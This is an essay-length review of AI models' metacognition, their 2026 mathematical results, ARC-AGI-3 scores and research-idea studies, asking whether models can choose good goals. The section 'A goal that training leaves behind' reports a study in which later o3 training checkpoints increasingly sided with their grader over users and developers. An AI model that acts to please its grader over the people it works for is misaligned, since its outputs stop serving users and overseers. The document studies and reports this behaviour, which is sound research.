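Training can improve both monitoring and control, at least on the tasks researchers have tried. Liu and colleagues describe a method that reduced repetition and improved accuracy by training reasoning and its control as separate components. Another method, which adds a reward for accurate self-assessment, made several models' expressions of uncertainty match their internal uncertainty more closely.

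It is much less clear whether such training carries over to new kinds of task. MAGELLAN transferred its estimates of its own ability to new goals, but those goals were all in the same small world. No study seems to have directly tested whether a model that learns when to give up on a mathematics problem also gets better at abandoning a bad medical diagnosis or a failing plan in a game.

### One ability or many habits

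The evidence is mixed on whether models' metacognition is a general ability. Servajean and Servajean found no significant difference in the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek across three tasks, as one would expect from a general ability. But Mistral's M-ratio differed by as much as 0.20 between tasks, and the confidence of all four models Cacioli tested was least informative in science. In Claude Opus 4.1, disowning an inserted word depended on an earlier layer than detecting an injected thought, so these two kinds of introspection probably use different mechanisms. Liu and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether one mechanism governs models' metacognition across tasks.

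A convincing test would train a model to judge its confidence and ration its effort in fields such as mathematics and programming, then try it on diagnosis and card games without further training. If the model had gained a general ability, its M-ratio should rise on the two-choice questions, and it should decide better when to stop or switch. These improvements should be larger than any gain in skill at the new tasks could explain. The model should also predict its own mistakes better than a second model that saw the same questions and answers, which would rule out inference from the text alone.

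Researchers could also test whether a single signal inside the model guides its stated confidence, its decisions to delegate and its decisions to stop. If so, weakening that signal should disrupt all three, even on unfamiliar tasks. If each depends on a separate signal, weakening one signal should leave the other two behaviours intact.

People might not pass such a test either, since psychologists still disagree about whether human metacognition is one ability or several.

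## How far models get with given goals, and whether they choose good ones

Models are imperfect at monitoring their own thinking, but in 2026 they still solved some of the hardest problems people gave them. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

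Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had told Patel that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

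AI has resolved other prominent open problems besides the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI does not seem to be mainly good at searching for counterexamples.

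These results show that models can solve hard, novel problems without some new capacity. Both OpenAI and Anthropic used internal models, so outsiders can't rule out an undisclosed ingredient, but nothing about the results suggests one. The models often built on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also do much of their best work by using known methods in unexpected places.

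### Who chose the problems

People chose nearly all of these problems. OpenAI set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. In October, OpenAI announced solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its agents, or 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) adds that OpenAI hasn't disclosed which problems the agents failed to solve, so nobody else can check whether the failures have something in common. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the prompt told the model not to be put off if a problem was open.

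Choosing a problem also includes stating it properly. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for a public list (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Agents can waste effort on badly stated problems. The website Left to Solve reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November, but Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of wrongly formulated questions.

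Models make important choices while pursuing a given goal. Alpöge guided Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, but he wrote in a letter, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier attempt, described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), is perhaps more revealing. A staff member asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a worthwhile smaller goal in a related problem, and raised the proven minimum share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

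In *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, Zucker describes how Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate, gave a model slightly more freedom. He sent ChatGPT 5.6 Pro a link to a list of conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines), told it to pick an unsolved one and find a counterexample, and took a nap. It refuted a conjecture that had been open for about 22 years. The model chose which conjecture to work on, but Hempstead had already supplied the list and decided that the result should be a counterexample. For such a task, it makes sense to pick the conjecture that looks easiest to refute, whether or not anyone would learn much from the answer.

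### Solving and understanding

Mathematicians care about this difference because they value problems for what people learn by solving them. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, three days before Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

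Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for progress in people's understanding, because hardly anyone could do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians would then simplify the idea and connect it to what they already knew, until a student could learn it from a textbook, and they would find new questions along the way. If a company can get a proof without anyone going through this process, the proof no longer shows that people understand more. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compares getting a proof this way to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it (Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

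The Riemann proof partly supports them. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. But researchers have come to understand the proof surprisingly quickly. Within five days, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again working with Claude, had cut it to 76,000 lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the central argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes to objects called elliptic curves and theta functions. By the end of the month, the company Axiom Math had announced that it had extended the method to other zeta functions.

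A machine's proof can give people new ideas if they work to extract them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, adds in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept some proofs that are too long for any one person to absorb.

The medallists' point about new questions is harder to answer. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are in limited supply, and that mathematicians find new ones by struggling with old ones, which gives them a feeling for what might be true and worth proving. If AI solves problems faster than people can come up with good ones, somebody or something else will have to supply them. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines, but doesn't predict, a future in which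 AI is far better than people at mathematics and progress still stalls.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of what a system does when nobody tells it the goal. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells and offers a few actions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. A person might press a key, see a block move, notice that a gap in the wall has the same shape as the block, and guess that the block belongs there. Later levels add complications, so the player has to build on what it has learned.

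ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scores a system on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between moves. The basic score for a completed level is:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human standard is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25% and one that takes 200 gets 1%. The formula follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skill, and it gives very little credit for trying every possible action. Low scores are hard to interpret, because a system could complete every level inefficiently and still score 1%.

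People with no instructions or previous experience solved all 135 environments, The Decoder reports. The standard for each level was originally the second-best human run. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, so the foundation switched to a standard closer to typical human play. The change makes the test easier. If the standard for a level rises from 20 actions to 30, the score of a system that takes 60 actions rises from 11% to 25%.

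Every leading model scored below 1% when the test was launched in March 2026. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last of these standard scores appeared in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on September 3, less than six months after the launch. The easier human standard can't account for the rise from 0.43% to 62.7%. To raise the score that much for the same play, the standard would have had to allow about twelve times as many actions.

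*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with an adapter for OpenAI's own interface. Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems that can run offline, scoring 72.56%.

The two columns suggest that many failures had little to do with finding the goal. In the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With OpenAI's settings, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the same model scored nearly five times as high, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A person who forgot the reason for each move after making it would presumably do badly too. Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and weren't made for the test.

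Some of the improvement may be narrower than it looks. Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning's test can't show what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on, and Astra's later scores may not have the same weakness.

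Even a perfect score would be limited evidence that a model can choose good goals. Every game has a goal set by its designer, so the player only has to infer it, and completing a level confirms the guess. A scientist choosing her next project has no such test, and may wait years to find out whether she chose well.

### Which questions are worth asking

The best controlled evidence on choosing research projects comes from two studies that compared AI and human ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts on language models and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write proposals on set topics. Other experts, who didn't know which proposals were the AI's, rated its ideas more novel (5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas) but perhaps slightly less feasible.

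In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 experts carry out ideas from the first study. Each expert received one idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper, which reviewers again rated blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's initial advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

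So the AI was better at producing ideas that sounded good than ideas that worked. The model is far too old for this result to show how well the models of late 2026 would do, and people had chosen the topics. But the method is still good, because judging only the proposals would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Machines posed mathematical questions that people found valuable long before language models existed. The list that Hempstead gave ChatGPT consists of conjectures from a program called Graffiti.pc. Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote its predecessor, Graffiti, in the 1980s. It calculated properties of a collection of graphs and proposed inequalities that held for all of them. In 1988, Fan Chung published a proof of one of Graffiti's conjectures, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between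 them.

Later versions of Graffiti kept a conjecture only if it was stronger for at least one graph than the conjectures they already had. This rule is a very crude kind of taste, but the conjectures it selected interested professional mathematicians. However, people had chosen the subject, the properties to calculate and the rule itself. Graffiti shows that a program can find good questions within a well-defined space, which is still some way from noticing that a new field of mathematics is worth starting.

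Language models can also judge the importance of questions that already exist. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) had models from several companies compare problems in pairs and combined their judgements into a ranking. OpenAI's October results included 90 of the 500. ProofAtlas says its ranking is not an expert consensus. Existing opinion also helped the models a lot, since the criteria include how famous a problem is and mathematicians have written a great deal about which problems matter. A harder test would be to have models rank questions that nobody has discussed yet, and then see which prove fruitful.

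AI has improved quickly at the research tasks people assign it in working laboratories. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to assign, and they may increasingly assign the kinds that agents do well. The figures therefore measure how well agents carry out parts of a research programme, and give almost no evidence of whether an agent could have planned a good one.

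### A goal that training leaves behind

A model may come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it took. Later versions sided more with the grader.

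Suppose a model learns that its grader likes short answers while its users like long ones. If it writes short answers, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may just prefer brevity. Now suppose a second copy learns that the grader likes long answers while the users like short ones, and it writes long answers. Both copies do what they believe the grader wants, which a preference for brevity can't explain.

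This is some evidence against Sutton's claim that language models have no goals, at least after reinforcement learning. The models' behaviour depended on whose wishes they believed they were meeting, and training strengthened that dependence. But this behaviour is weak evidence that a model can *set* a goal. Training rewarded whatever scored well, and siding with the grader tends to score well, so o3 came to do it without OpenAI asking it to and without choosing that aim from several it had considered.

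People also get many of their goals without choosing them. A child doesn't decide to like sweet food or want her parents' approval. We usually say someone has chosen a goal only when they can think about it, compare it with others and perhaps give it up, as when the chemist leaves batteries for church organs. A goal absorbed from training is the model's own in that it guides behaviour without an instruction, but by this standard the model hasn't chosen it. It could become a chosen goal if the model could examine it and drop it for a reason, which this experiment did not test.

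The result also matters for research, because a model trained to propose projects and rewarded for high ratings from a panel might learn what the panel likes. The AI ideas that reviewers admired before anyone carried them out show how far reviewers' preferences can diverge from what works, although that system had not been trained on those reviewers' ratings.

### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. The mathematical results fit their description well. A model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the evidence that models can choose a good research project is thin and partly negative. Understanding AI similarly describes a hypothetical world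 where models solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

Physics may show the same pattern. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Several theories might be mathematically consistent, and only experiments can decide between them. But physicists have also failed at this for decades, so the attempt isn't a fair test of whether AI is unusually bad at open-ended work.

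It is hard to establish that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing, because progress on open-ended tasks is hard to measure. The answer can also depend on the measure used. Suppose success rises from 20% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 40% on open-ended ones. The difference has grown from 15 percentage points to 40, but the ratio has fallen from four to two, so the gap could be described as either widening or narrowing.

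OpenAI's own figures don't fit this distinction neatly. Software can test much of the code that serves models, but agents did badly at writing it. They did much better at monitoring training runs, which can require judging whether something odd is a problem. Familiarity with a company's systems, or how much harm a small mistake does, may matter as much as whether a task has a checkable answer. So Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that the gap is currently large, but their claim that it is widening is less certain.

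### A missing capacity or a missing signal

One explanation for the gap is that models lack a capacity for deciding what is worth doing, and that better training on assigned tasks will not give them one. Another is that they could learn to do this but have had little useful feedback. A proof-checker can show within minutes whether a proof is valid, while the value of a new question may take ten years to become clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Zvi), which implies that these methods reach their limit where testing becomes hard.

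If the problem is a missing training signal, models should get better at open-ended work once developers find a way to score it, without any new kind of mechanism. The history of science could provide such scores. A developer could train a model only on papers published before 2000, ask it which open questions would prove most fruitful, and reward it according to what happened over the next twenty years. The developer could then score thousands of answers quickly, instead of waiting years to judge one. The model should also improve in fields the developer left out of the training, and the questions it came up with itself should prove fruitful when people worked on them.

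If the model lacks a capacity, it might get better at predicting which questions became popular without getting better at inventing them. Its proposals would still impress reviewers but disappoint the people who carried them out. It would also perform worse in unfamiliar fields, much as Opus 5 did worse when Ning's game combined rules in an unusual way.

A failure would mean little unless the training were broad, because a model that has practised on only one kind of question may do badly on others for lack of practice. Historical records are also seriously incomplete, because they show what came of the questions people pursued but not what would have come of those nobody asked. A model trained on them could therefore learn to prefer fashionable topics.

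The ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason not to infer a missing capacity from a low score. In March, models scored below 1% on its games, which require them to work out the goal for themselves. By September, a general-purpose model with suitable settings had a nearly perfect score. This favours the missing-signal explanation for inferring goals, though developers may have trained on similar games. Models could improve similarly at choosing research questions, but games confirm a correct guess almost immediately, and research lacks that feedback.

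Human researchers manage with very little of this feedback. A mathematician may work on only a few dozen serious problems in her career, yet she learns to recognise a promising one. Supervisors help by suggesting problems that will develop her skills, and colleagues help by showing interest in the ideas they value. A sceptic could reasonably say that models lack this capacity to learn so much from so few examples. If so, models would need to learn more efficiently, and they would gain the ability to choose goals as a result.
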